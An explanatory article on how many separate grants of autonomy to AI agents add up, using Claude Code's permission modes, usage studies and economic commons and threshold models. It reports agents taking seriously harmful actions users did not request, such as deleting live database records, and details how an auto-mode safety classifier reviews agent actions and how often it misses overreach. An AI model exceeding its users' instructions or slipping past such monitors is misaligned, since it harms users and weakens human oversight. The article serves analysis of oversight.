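# Aggregate delegation to AI as an outcome of many separate decisions

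## What is aggregate delegation to AI?

Aggregate delegation to AI is the sum of the decisions across a society that let AI systems act without a human approving each step, together with everything the systems do under those decisions. People make these decisions separately. For example, a programmer lets an AI tool run tests unattended because the approval prompts are tedious, and a shop lets one answer customers because customers write at night. Each may be deciding sensibly, and neither has any reason to think about the rest of the country. The worry is that such decisions could still add up to a level of reliance on AI, and of freedom for AI, that nobody chose and many people would reject.

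The systems that matter most here are AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. This definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the US developer Anthropic of how people use its Claude models. The study notes that the field has no agreed definition. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense, but the same model becomes one when somebody connects it to a mailbox or a command line.

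A grant of autonomy is a decision to let an agent take some kind of action without a human approving each instance. For example, a user makes a grant by telling an agent that it may always run a certain kind of command, which the agent might then run thousands of times. Approving a single command is not a grant, because it covers only that command.

### Who makes a grant

Developers, firms and users all make grants, and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, shows them at work on a single setting.

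The developer makes the first decision by choosing the default, the setting a product has until someone changes it. In February 2026, Claude Code's default was "Manual" mode, in which the program asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands on the computer or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions in "auto mode" on several subscription plans, and it has since extended that default to terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

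Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for product reasons. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company suspected that many of them clicked without reading. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a mock environment on code that wasn't theirs, so people guarding their own projects may well do better, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the gap is wide, and the new default could easily make the average session safer than the old one.

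Administrators at the firm that deploys the agent can use managed settings, which employees cannot override, to choose the mode in which everyone's sessions start or to forbid auto mode. Garner Health used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so that its software process no longer depended on manually maintained lists of permitted commands.

The user decides last. When Claude Code, in Manual mode, needs permission to run a project's test suite, the user can give one of four answers, listed in Anthropic's guide to permissions: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. "Don't ask again" saves a rule that covers later sessions anywhere in the same project. "Switch to auto mode" leaves the remaining approvals to the classifier. Either choice takes about a second, and the saved rule can stay in effect for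 months.

Defaults affect aggregate delegation because they determine which choice takes effort. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, so users had to act to grant it autonomy, whereas new users now have to act to withhold it. They can return to Manual mode with one key combination, but anyone who never changes the settings works under a grant made by Anthropic or an employer. Grants also vary enormously in size, from a single test command in one project to every new session on several plans, so aggregate delegation is not the sum of millions of equally small decisions.

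### Independence and dependence

A grant raises independence, which is how much AI systems do without human review or approval. Dependence is how much people or institutions would lose without the AI systems they use. Either can rise alone, though they often rise together and so are easy to confuse.

An AI agent can work largely on its own even when people hardly depend on it. For its study of autonomy, Anthropic had Claude score almost a million agent actions from 1 to 10 on how independently the agent seemed to be operating, and again on how much harm a mistake could do. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. If the agent sending them disappeared, somebody would type the email or people would look at their calendars.

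A doctor might use an AI system to read scans, check every reading before signing it, and after some years be unable to read a scan unaided. A human still approves every reading, so the system's independence hasn't risen by the formal measure, but the hospital's dependence on it has. If the hospital lost the system, it would have to retrain or replace the doctor before it could continue reading scans.

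A doctor who cannot read a scan alone is badly placed to check an AI's reading of it, so some of the doctor's approvals will be approvals in name only. More generally, a nominally supervised system can become a rubber stamp, so it matters whether the human has the time, information and incentive to contest what the machine proposes, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026). People who receive too many requests to verify an agent's steps may also drift into approving by rule of thumb, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). Anthropic's testers showed a similar pattern, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen fifty or more prompts. Lost skill and fatigue can therefore make AI more independent in practice without anyone granting it more independence, and a count of such grants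 would miss the change.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "AI delegation" to cover more than delegation to agents. For them, a person delegates by using an AI system's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought, even if the system only produces text. This gives no agent any autonomy, so it doesn't count toward the total defined above, though it may well add to society's dependence on AI. No one knows how common it is, because most of the studies that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno reviewed recorded people's willingness, intentions or self-reported use, and few observed what people did with the advice.

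### Kahn's small decisions

The idea that sensible small choices can add up to an unwelcome large outcome is much older than AI agents. The name still used for it comes from the economist Alfred Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966).

In Kahn's argument, a customer decides about one candy bar or one trip, while a business adds up what many customers did over a long time to decide whether to keep a whole service going. The customers therefore settle the larger question without ever being asked it. Suppose a hundred consumers each choose option x, and the market responds with outcome X, which is just the sum of those choices. Kahn argues, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, that the same hundred people would not necessarily have voted for X if asked.

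People can each get what they chose and still dislike the combined result. Each person who picks x over an alternative y assumes that y will still be there tomorrow. Every such choice contributes slightly to y's disappearance, but no single one makes a noticeable difference, so it would be odd, even irrational, for a consumer to weigh the survival of y when buying one x. If enough people buy x, however, y disappears, and some of them would have paid to keep it.

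Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, where he taught at Cornell University. The train was the only reliable way into town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when conditions were good. The railway didn't earn enough to cover its costs and ended the service, to the dismay of people who had seldom used it. As a test for such cases, Kahn proposed asking each resident how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train available. If the pledges came to more than people had been spending on fares, the closure was a market failure, because residents valued having the train as a backup but could pay for it only one trip at a time.

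In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist William Odum (1982) retells the story in the same terms and adds that most of Ithaca's inhabitants would have preferred to keep the train. Futility Closet dates the closure to May 1959, but that month the Lehigh Valley Railroad only withdrew its best-known train, the Black Diamond, and cut its passenger service to four main-line trains. Its Maple Leaf ran until February 1961. The error hardly affects the argument. A more serious weakness is that Kahn based his claim about what the travellers would have pledged on what he called an "introspective experiment", meaning that he asked himself.

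Odum's cases are better supported, at least as to what happened. Between 1950 and 1970, the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their marshland through hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts. Nobody planned the loss. Odum describes the result as a big decision made after the fact, as small decisions accumulated and the higher levels of government never addressed the central question. He thought the public would probably have supported preservation if asked, which is also a guess, though a more plausible one.

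In the comparison with AI, the human way of doing a task corresponds to the Ithaca train. Examples are a doctor's ability to read a scan unaided and an office's knowledge of how to run its accounts by hand. Each use of an AI system is a reasonable purchase, but no buyer pays for the gradual loss of the human alternative. The railway's managers eventually had to look at the accounts and decide whether to keep running the train, whereas nobody has to make a comparable decision about AI.

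### The argument in four premises and a conclusion

Put in Kahn's form, the argument about AI has four premises, and the fifth line below is the conclusion drawn from them.

1. Developers, firms and users grant autonomy locally, for reasons to do with their own product, business or task.
2. The effects of these grants combine into a society-wide level of independence and dependence.
3. Nobody decides what that level should be.
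4. The level may be one that most people would reject if someone put it to them directly.
5. So society needs some means of registering the total, or of limiting it.

There is good evidence for the first premise, that most people and organizations decide what to delegate to AI for reasons about their own affairs. Anthropic wanted fewer interruptions and fewer accidents, and Garner Health wanted one process for the whole company. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied what people want agents to do for them in everyday life and work. Participants' choices reflected how far they trusted the AI, whether they stood to gain money, and how much they valued taking part in the activity themselves. Some people surely refuse AI for wider reasons, but the premise is only about most people.

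The second premise, that the effects combine, is also a factual claim. It is trivially true in the sense that any set of actions has a sum, but the more interesting claim is that the sum has effects no single grant has. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that if large parts of a population consult the same few AI systems, their decisions become correlated, which cannot happen when only one person does so. Commons models supply other examples, in which each party gains by using a shared resource more but all lose when everyone does. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, feared losing track of millions of agents whose joint behaviour nobody foresaw or intended. The premise leaves open whether the combined effect is harmful. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can bring expertise to people who could never afford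 a professional, and that varied models and personal prompts may keep decisions diverse.

The third premise, that nobody decides the level of delegation, is also a factual claim, but whether it is true depends on what counts as deciding. Anthropic made one deliberate choice that changed the starting point for a very large number of Claude Code sessions, but it was not deciding how much of a society's work AI agents should do unreviewed. A government that watches total delegation grow and does nothing might also count as having made a decision.

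The fourth premise contains two claims. The first, that people would reject the total, is a factual prediction about a vote, but it is hard to test, as Kahn's appeal to introspection shows. The second, that their rejection would make the total bad, is a value judgement, and people do sometimes reject arrangements that serve them well. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) considers the reply that giving up capacities for a safer and more predictable life is an ordinary trade, as when single cells became parts of bodies. The paper accepts much of this, but it treats the question of who would get to decide that AI systems may take over most of human agency as a political one with no simple solution. The extreme form of this worry is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power.

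The conclusion that society needs a way to register or limit the total is a value judgement, and it doesn't follow from the four premises alone. It also depends on the view that an unwanted total would do enough harm to justify the burden of counting or limiting it, including whatever people would lose by using AI less. Registering the total is a much smaller step than limiting it, and someone could easily accept registering it but not limiting it. Someone could also accept the first three premises and be unconcerned about the total. Nobody decided how many restaurants a city has either, and hardly anyone thinks the number needs a vote. Defenders of the argument have to give reasons for thinking that delegation to AI is more like the marshes, where the loss was large and hard to undo and the people affected would probably have objected.

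## How much autonomy are people and firms granting now?

Experienced users of AI agents grant them more autonomy than beginners do, and people use agents far more than they did a year ago. The share of work that humans supervise has fallen in some products and risen in others, with no clear overall trend. Most of the measurements come from Anthropic's studies of its own usage logs, which cover only its customers, so the results don't simply generalize to society as a whole.

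### Autonomy in Claude Code and on the API

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy has the most detailed measurements, drawn from two sources. In Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions and time how long the agent worked before stopping. On its public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their products, it could see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email. Claude scored a sample of 998,481 of these calls for autonomy and risk. It also did the rest of the classifying, because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data.

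In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent never stops to ask permission, in about 20% of sessions. People who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Manual mode was the default, so these users had chosen to switch the prompts off. The increase doesn't prove that individuals grew more trusting. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been readier to trust the agent from the start.

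Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn starts with the user's message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.) Anthropic's explanation for both increases is that beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

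The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat from mid-January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects the decline came from these new users and from people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

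The longest turns had lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that users' trust and ambition were growing, and that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have made similar arguments, The Decoder noted. All three companies earn money when people delegate more, which is a reason for caution about their conclusion, though not about the timings.

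On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper limit on the human involvement visible to the classifier, because Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't there but was nearly always right when it found none. Firms may also have people check the agents' work later, where Anthropic couldn't see them. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on difficult tasks and 87% on the simplest ones. People find it harder to approve every step when there are many, and experienced users may bring the harder tasks.

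### What happens when users must approve every step

Permission prompts are supposed to make people look at an action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and it describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high approval rate, whether 93% or the later 97%, doesn't prove carelessness. But the experiment with professional testers suggests that many approvals are reflexive.

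When Anthropic announced the new default, it reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan is easier to disagree with than a command, because users know what they want built but may not know or care which command gets them there.

Many people let AI agents run commands without asking permission. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some kind of command without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either skipped permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The realistic alternative to automated review was therefore often no review. Anthropic reports that its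 business customer Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward turning the checks off.

In auto mode, an agent can read files and edit files inside the project without a check by the classifier. The classifier quickly checks most other actions and errs toward blocking them. If it flags an action, it reviews that action more slowly and decides whether to allow it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

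In Anthropic's early tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second sample is small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The company advised at the time that auto mode was much better than having no checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

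Few people seem to review that carefully, which is the strongest argument for the new default. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those under manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users picked their own mode and may have brought different work to each, but it also favors auto mode. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approvals but noted that it still missed some of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

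In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default beyond Claude Code, in most of its Claude apps on several subscription plans. This makes later usage figures harder to interpret, because a session without human approvals no longer means that the user chose to do without them. People worried about accidents have reason to welcome the change, but it also increases how much AI systems do without a human across several products at once, which is a separate concern.

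### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users still supervise AI, but they watch the work and intervene instead of approving each action. The company argues that this can be effective oversight. It recommends that regulators not require a human to approve every action, since this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer.

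A later analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), supports part of this. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around ten actions.

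People who knew more about the task also delegated more per instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. Experts' sessions succeeded more often too. On a measure that required hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, so the experts weren't simply choosing easier work. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people delegate more only because they have stopped caring.

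Two surveys from late 2026 also found that many programmers actively supervise their agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69% interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52% check the result afterwards. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 57% watch the agent's output and step in.

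But people interrupt mostly to get the result they want. In the February study, they most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Wu and colleagues' respondents most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how well users guard against harm, particularly harm to somebody else. Even after the rise from 5% to 9%, users let about nine turns in ten run without interruption.

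Wu and colleagues came closest to testing whether people who grant more autonomy compensate by checking more carefully elsewhere. They asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, and how often they approved each of seven kinds of action, from going online to reading secret files, without close review. If developers compensated, those who granted more autonomy would review actions more closely or use more safeguards. Higher autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 pairings, and it was not associated with any difference in the use of safeguards in any of 110 pairings.

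Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing code does not catch every harm, because an agent can delete data or expose a password while producing a good program. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

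Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

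These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative. Wu and colleagues offered respondents $6 and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out bots, duplicates and people who had rushed. People probably overstate their diligence in surveys, though, so the true rate of close review may well be lower. Salerno and colleagues got similar results, with 48% of respondents saying they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved them by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

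The studies support Anthropic's reading for the result of the work but cast doubt on it for the steps along the way. Experienced users still decide what they want and often check whether they got it, but many no longer look closely at what the agent does in between. That may be reasonable where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, as is true of most mistakes in software. Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run a program and see whether it works. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

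How much autonomy an agent gets also depends heavily on who grants it. In Wu and colleagues' data, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, compared with about 2% for differences between activities. Even for testing, which most respondents were happy to delegate, 12% kept the agent under close supervision. Two people with the same job and the same tool may grant very different amounts of autonomy, so a change in who uses agents could change the overall level of autonomy even if no individual changes their habits.

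### Chat is moving differently

Outside coding, the evidence that delegation is increasing is less clear. The Anthropic Economic Index, which reports on what people use Claude for, divides conversations into two types. In automated conversations, Claude completes a task with little input from the user. In collaborative ones, which Anthropic calls "augmentation", the user learns something, works through several versions with Claude, or has it check their work. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) traced the split on Claude.ai, the chat product. The last column below shows directive conversations, the most hands-off kind of automated use, in which the user hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth.

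| Month | Collaborative | Automated | Of which directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Automation rose rapidly between the first two rows, but collaborative use then partly recovered. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, may have caused the recovery. They still think the underlying trend is toward automation, because its share was higher in November than in the previous January, but with only three data points that is a guess.

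Anthropic (2026) reported in March that, in a week of data from February, collaborative use of Claude.ai had risen slightly again and the automated share of API traffic had dropped sharply. People who had joined at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks in the directive way. In Claude Code, by contrast, more experienced users tend to use auto-approval more.

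Both patterns can be real, because people do different things in the two products. Programming work has been moving out of the chat window and into Claude Code and other tools that use the API. If the tasks people are most willing to delegate leave the chat window, the remaining conversations will look more collaborative even if nobody delegates any less. The move also made Claude Code a large part of API traffic. Claude Code splits its work into many small calls, which may have affected how the classifier labelled them.

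Anthropic's June 2026 report offers better evidence that autonomy depends on the product. Claude rated from 1 to 5 how much it had decided for itself in each conversation. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work. The average gap was 0.37 points, and Anthropic attributes about two thirds of it to people delegating more of the same kind of task. A blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code. Much of the gap remained when the same model did the work in both places, so the choice of product probably affects autonomy more than the choice of model.

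People who delegate heavily to AI mostly seem to like it. For the same report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. Those with a larger share of automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. They were also as likely as everyone else to say that they were learning more with AI. These are expectations and self-assessments from regular Claude users, most of them men and many of them programmers, and Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose a skill without noticing. Still, the findings count against the claim that users would reject the present level of delegation.

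### What firms are doing

Companies have mostly moved people into supervising AI, at least in the early stages. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on interviews at more than 20 companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. Wherever these firms deployed generative AI, they increasingly asked employees to oversee tasks they had previously done themselves. For example, some customer service representatives went from talking to customers to monitoring a bot's conversations with them, and lawyers went from drafting and searching documents to reviewing the software's output.

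The change resembles what happened to pilots after autopilots arrived and to machinists after computers began to control their mills. Supervising can be skilled, well-paid work, as it is in a nuclear power station, or it can consist of checking machine output all day. Armstrong and Shah stress that employers have a good deal of choice about which it becomes, and they found that firms had used the technology in widely different ways. If they are right, competition hasn't yet forced every firm to delegate the same amount.

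Over time, the firms studied also became more likely to buy AI tools than to build them, which makes suppliers' choices, including their defaults, more important. These firms were among the few willing to discuss their experiments, and most were large, so they aren't representative of business in general. Many of the tools they used only drafted text or answered questions for an employee, so the firms granted them no autonomy.

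Larger surveys of executives give mixed results. *Agentic AI Adoption Is Outpacing Corporate Redesign, MIT SMR–BCG Study Finds*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that firms were taking up agents faster than they had taken up earlier kinds of AI. It describes a global survey of more than 2,100 executives by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, a firm that sells advice on this kind of change. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives reported that AI had had no effect on their organization's employment or productivity. These findings are compatible, because a firm that has adopted an agent may have given it very little to do.

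### More use, whatever the supervised share

The growth in use is much clearer than any change in supervision. Wu and colleagues note that 31% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI agents, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. The share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, where coding agents were active more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to Anthropic, and the average Claude Code user now spends 20 hours a week with the tool. These figures concern programmers, who took up agents early. Software made up nearly half of the API tool calls in the February sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

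Aggregate delegation depends on both the volume of use and the share that humans supervise, so unsupervised use can grow even as the supervised share rises. Suppose agents make 100 tool calls and a human is involved in 73 of them, the same rate as on Anthropic's API, leaving 27 without a human. If the number of calls then triples and human involvement rises to 80%, 60 calls have no human involved, more than twice as many as before.

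The least supervised use of AI agents is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic's analysis of who decides what covers only sessions in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. It leaves out agents that other programs start automatically. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity and lists measuring them among its priorities.

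## Why might sensible separate choices produce a bad total?

Sensible choices can add up to a bad total if part of the cost of each one falls on somebody else. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on somebody else an externality. Several models explain how externalities could lead to too much delegation to AI. They rest on different assumptions about why people delegate, and they don't all imply that the total is a problem.

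### The tragedy of the commons

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it sells for, which Hardin counts as a gain of nearly 1. The extra grazing does damage that Hardin counts as a loss of 1, but all the herdsmen share it, so the animal's owner bears only a fraction. He therefore gains by adding the animal, and gains again by adding another. Since every herdsman reasons the same way, together they ruin the pasture.

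Hardin, a biologist, applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something harmful into a shared resource instead of taking something out. Each polluter's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning up the waste before releasing it. This version fits AI agents better, because a firm that lets an agent publish code or send messages without review saves its own staff's time, while other people deal with many of the mistakes. Hardin also noted that owners can fence a pasture but not the air, so private property does little to prevent pollution.

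Understanding the trap isn't enough to escape it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that, contrary to a common assumption, rational, self-interested members of a large group won't act on their shared interests unless somebody forces them or offers each one a separate reward for helping. This holds even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it, because each member's contribution is a burden to that member and hardly affects the result. Members of small groups may contribute voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for them all.

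### An example with 1,000 firms

Suppose 1,000 firms each decide whether to let their AI agents act unreviewed. A firm that delegates in this way gains 5, whatever the others do. But if k firms delegate, their unreviewed agents cause k²/100,000 of harm to every firm, whether or not it delegates.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 competing firms delegate. If the last firm holds back, it still suffers the harm the others cause and ends at about −9.98. If it delegates too, the harm rises to 10, but the firm gains 5 and ends at −5. The first firm to delegate does even better, since it gains 5 and suffers almost nothing. Each firm is better off delegating however many others do, so all 1,000 delegate and each ends at −5, whereas each would have ended at 0 if none had delegated.

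Out of concern for the others, a firm could still choose not to delegate. It would give up 5, spare itself a harm of 0.02 and spare the other firms about 20 in total, but those 999 firms would still be delegating.

The firms as a group still do best with some delegation. When k firms delegate, they gain 5k together, and the harm summed over all 1,000 firms is k²/100. The gain exceeds the harm by the most at k = 250, where the firms gain 1,250 and lose 625. The 250th firm to delegate gains 5 and adds 4.99 to the total harm, while the 251st would also gain 5 but add 5.01. If more than 500 firms delegate, the harm exceeds the gains, and the group would do better with no delegation.

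Even the best total leaves most firms worse off. The 250 firms that delegate end at about 4.4 each, while the other 750 end at about −0.6 because they suffer harm and gain nothing. Unless the delegating firms shared their gains, those 750 might well vote for no delegation.

The results change a great deal if the harm is smaller:

| Size of the harm | Best number of delegating firms | Result for each firm if all delegate |
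|---|---|---|
| k²/100,000 | 250 | −5 |
| Half as large | 500 | 0 |
| A quarter as large | 1,000 | +2.5 |

With a quarter of the harm, universal delegation is the best possible outcome. But the firms behave the same way in all three rows, because a firm's own choice barely affects the harm it suffers. Someone who observed only that all 1,000 firms had delegated couldn't tell whether the outcome was good or bad. The commons model therefore gives a reason why nothing would stop the total from rising too far, but it can't show that the total is too high. To show that, defenders of the argument need evidence about the size of the harm.

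They also need to know how the harm grows. In the example it grows with the square of the number of delegating firms, so the first few firms do very little harm. This would be about right if the harm came from different firms' agents getting in each other's way, since the number of pairs of firms grows roughly with the square. If the harm instead grew in proportion to the number of delegating firms, reaching the same 10 when everyone delegates, each firm would add 10 to the total harm to gain 5, no matter how many others had delegated. The best total would then be zero.

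Heavy reliance on the same systems could also make harm grow quickly. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno draw on research into "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use one algorithm. Society can end up worse off even when the algorithm makes each decision-maker more accurate, because a population needs some variety in its decisions to solve problems and correct errors. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect the effect to depend on measurable factors, such as how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are and how often people act on them.

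### Two models of competing firms

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) develops a more detailed commons model, in which firms replace workers with AI and the shared resource is customers' spending. Replacing workers isn't the same as granting AI autonomy, since a firm can supervise the AI closely, but the incentives take the same form.

In the paper's illustrative figures, a worker costs 100 for a task that AI can do for 30, so automating the task saves the firm 70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so the industry's firms together lose 35 in sales. In a market with very many firms, the firm that automated bears almost none of this loss.

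Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and each firm keeps automating until the extra cost of fitting AI to the next task reaches 70. If the firms chose together, they would stop at 35. In the model this cost rises steadily, so competing firms automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits, and workers lose as well. With only two firms, each bears half the lost sales, and they automate one and a half times as much as would be best. A monopolist bears the whole loss and stops at 35.

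Cheaper AI spreads the problem to more markets. If AI cost 90 per task instead of 30, automating a task would save only 10, and a firm in a three-firm market would lose almost 12 in sales by doing it, so it wouldn't automate. At a cost of 30, a firm automates in any market with two or more firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that foresight doesn't prevent this. Every firm in the model can foresee the fall in sales, but automating is still its best choice whatever its rivals do, so no firm has a reason to keep a voluntary agreement to limit automation.

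The model's result depends heavily on how soon laid-off workers replace their income. If they quickly find equally well-paid work, no spending disappears and there is no trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that earlier waves of automation largely corrected themselves as new kinds of work appeared. They also chose their figures to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data. They have shown that well-informed firms could automate too much, but not that firms are doing so.

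*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) reaches a similar result for investment firms. In its model, firms adopt AI until the last adopter's extra returns only just cover the cost. This is more AI than is best for the market as a whole, because each adopter makes the others' trading signals less valuable and the market more fragile without bearing the resulting losses. Fund managers' career worries increase adoption further. Any firm that stops upgrading falls behind, so spending on AI keeps growing even though the firms earn no more from it.

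### Threshold cascades

In Hardin's model, each party gains by delegating no matter how many others do. In practice, the gain may depend on what others have already done. A supplier has little reason to let an agent negotiate prices until its customers accept offers from agents, and a law firm may be able to charge for human review until its rivals drop the review and cut their fees.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices of this kind in the 1970s. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists applause, jaywalking, bank runs and attendance at faculty seminars among the applications he suggested. His main finding was that the same group may be able to settle at several levels of participation. In his housing model, for example, people who would accept neighbours from another ethnic group up to some proportion can still end up in neighbourhoods with almost no mixing.

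Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, adapted Schelling's idea into a general model. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was riots, but he also listed the spread of innovations as a use, and the model carries over easily to firms deciding whether to delegate to AI.

Suppose each of 100 firms delegates once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The firm with threshold 0 delegates first, the firm with threshold 1 follows, then the firm with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have delegated. If the second firm's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first firm would still delegate, but every other firm would be waiting for at least two. The total would stay at one, though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

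A journalist comparing the two groups would probably describe one as enthusiastic about AI and the other as wary, though they are almost identical. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. In the group that adopted, 99 of the 100 firms wouldn't have delegated alone, and one of them delegated only after all the others had. The model also doesn't specify which total the firms would prefer. A firm's threshold is the point at which joining becomes worthwhile for it, given what the others are doing, and a firm may join while wishing that nobody had started.

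People's own choices are weak evidence of whether they would reject the present level of delegation. In a survey by Anthropic, heavy delegators were more optimistic than other users about their pay and job security. They may well be content with their own choices, given what everyone else is doing, but they weren't asked about the total amount of delegation. A low total would be just as hard to interpret, because people might be eager to delegate but waiting for others to go first.

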